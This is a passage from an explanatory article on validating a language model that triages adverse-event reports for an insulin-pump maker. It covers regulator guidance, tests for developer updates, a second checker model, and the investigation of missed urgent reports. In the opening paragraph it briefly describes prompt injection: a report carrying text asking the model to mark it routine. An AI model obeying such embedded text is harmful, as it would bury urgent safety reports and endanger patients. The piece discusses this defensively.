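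A language model will also respond to almost any input. Reports may arrive as long email chains or as complaints about the price of insulin. Someone could include text that the model treats as an instruction, such as a request to mark the report as routine. The GAMP guide covers deliberate attacks of this kind on models and their data. The company can include inputs like these in the test, but it cannot anticipate all of them.

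Unknown training data are a problem here too, because drug companies have to search medical journals for side effects and the model may already have learned from the same published cases. As in manufacturing, the company can limit its tests to reports it received after the model's release.

Information from the developer cannot replace the company's own test. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that even the master files FDA proposes for device makers' suppliers would not authorise a model for any use in a device. Good results from the developer can help the insulin company choose a model, but they don't show how well the model recognises severe low blood sugar in a patient's own words.

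Updates by the developer are harder to control. Arnold & Porter reports that FDA is considering options for handling changes to generative AI devices, from recording them in the maker's quality system to requiring FDA authorisation first. FDA also asks how makers should detect changes made by others and, according to Covington, mentions contracts and technical controls.

The insulin company could fix the model's version by contract and run the same 300 stored reports through the model every night. If an update changed one answer in a hundred, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one of the 300 would change. This test works only if the model normally gives the same answer to the same report, and it doesn't show whether a change is an improvement. The developer may also retire the old version, and the company would then have to validate a new one on the developer's schedule.

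In its software assurance guidance, FDA suggests that a maker unable to audit a software supplier look at the supplier's certifications, development practices and security records instead. These show how carefully the supplier works, but finding out how many urgent reports the model would miss requires testing it on real ones.

Regulators have not settled these questions. In October 2026, American and British officials discussed their work on frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

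### Can one AI check another?

CIOMS suggests that companies could use a second, independent model to check the reports that the main model marked routine and send any that look urgent to a person.

Suppose the main model misses 200 urgent reports a year and the checker recognises 90% of urgent reports in general. The checker would find 180 of the 200 if their mistakes were unrelated, but reports that one model has already misjudged are probably harder than average. If the checker found only 60, 140 would still be missed.

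To find out which is closer to the truth, the company would have to test the checker on reports that the main model had missed, and a good model misses few. Suppose the company has collected 30 such reports and the checker finds 24 of them, or 80%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 92%, so between 15 and 77 of the 200 misses could remain.

Even a mediocre checker can be worth having. If it wrongly flagged 2% of the 180,000 routine reports, experts would spend about 300 hours reading 3,600 extra reports, but they would find at least 60 missed urgent reports. If they instead read 3,600 routine reports chosen at random, they would find about four.

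However, the checker doesn't flag urgent reports that both models miss, so experts still have to read a random sample to estimate how many there are. The checker also has its own intended use, so the company has to validate it and test it again after updates.

### Investigating a missed report

When the monthly sample turns up a missed report, software can show which version of the model handled it and what text the model received. Usually only an expert can work out why the report matters and which other reports might be like it.

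For example, an expert might find a message in the routine pile from a man who "woke up on the kitchen floor with the pump beeping". The model may have treated it as a complaint about noise. A diabetes specialist would suspect that the man had passed out from low blood sugar and that the pump's alarm had failed to wake him. The pump, as well as the model, could be at fault.

The specialist would then search the database for other patients who had woken up on the floor, slept through an alarm or needed help from a relative. If there were 40 such reports, the company would have to assess each one, report the serious cases to FDA and find out whether the alarm was too quiet. People would have to read all the routine reports about that pump until the company had corrected the model and tested it on new reports.
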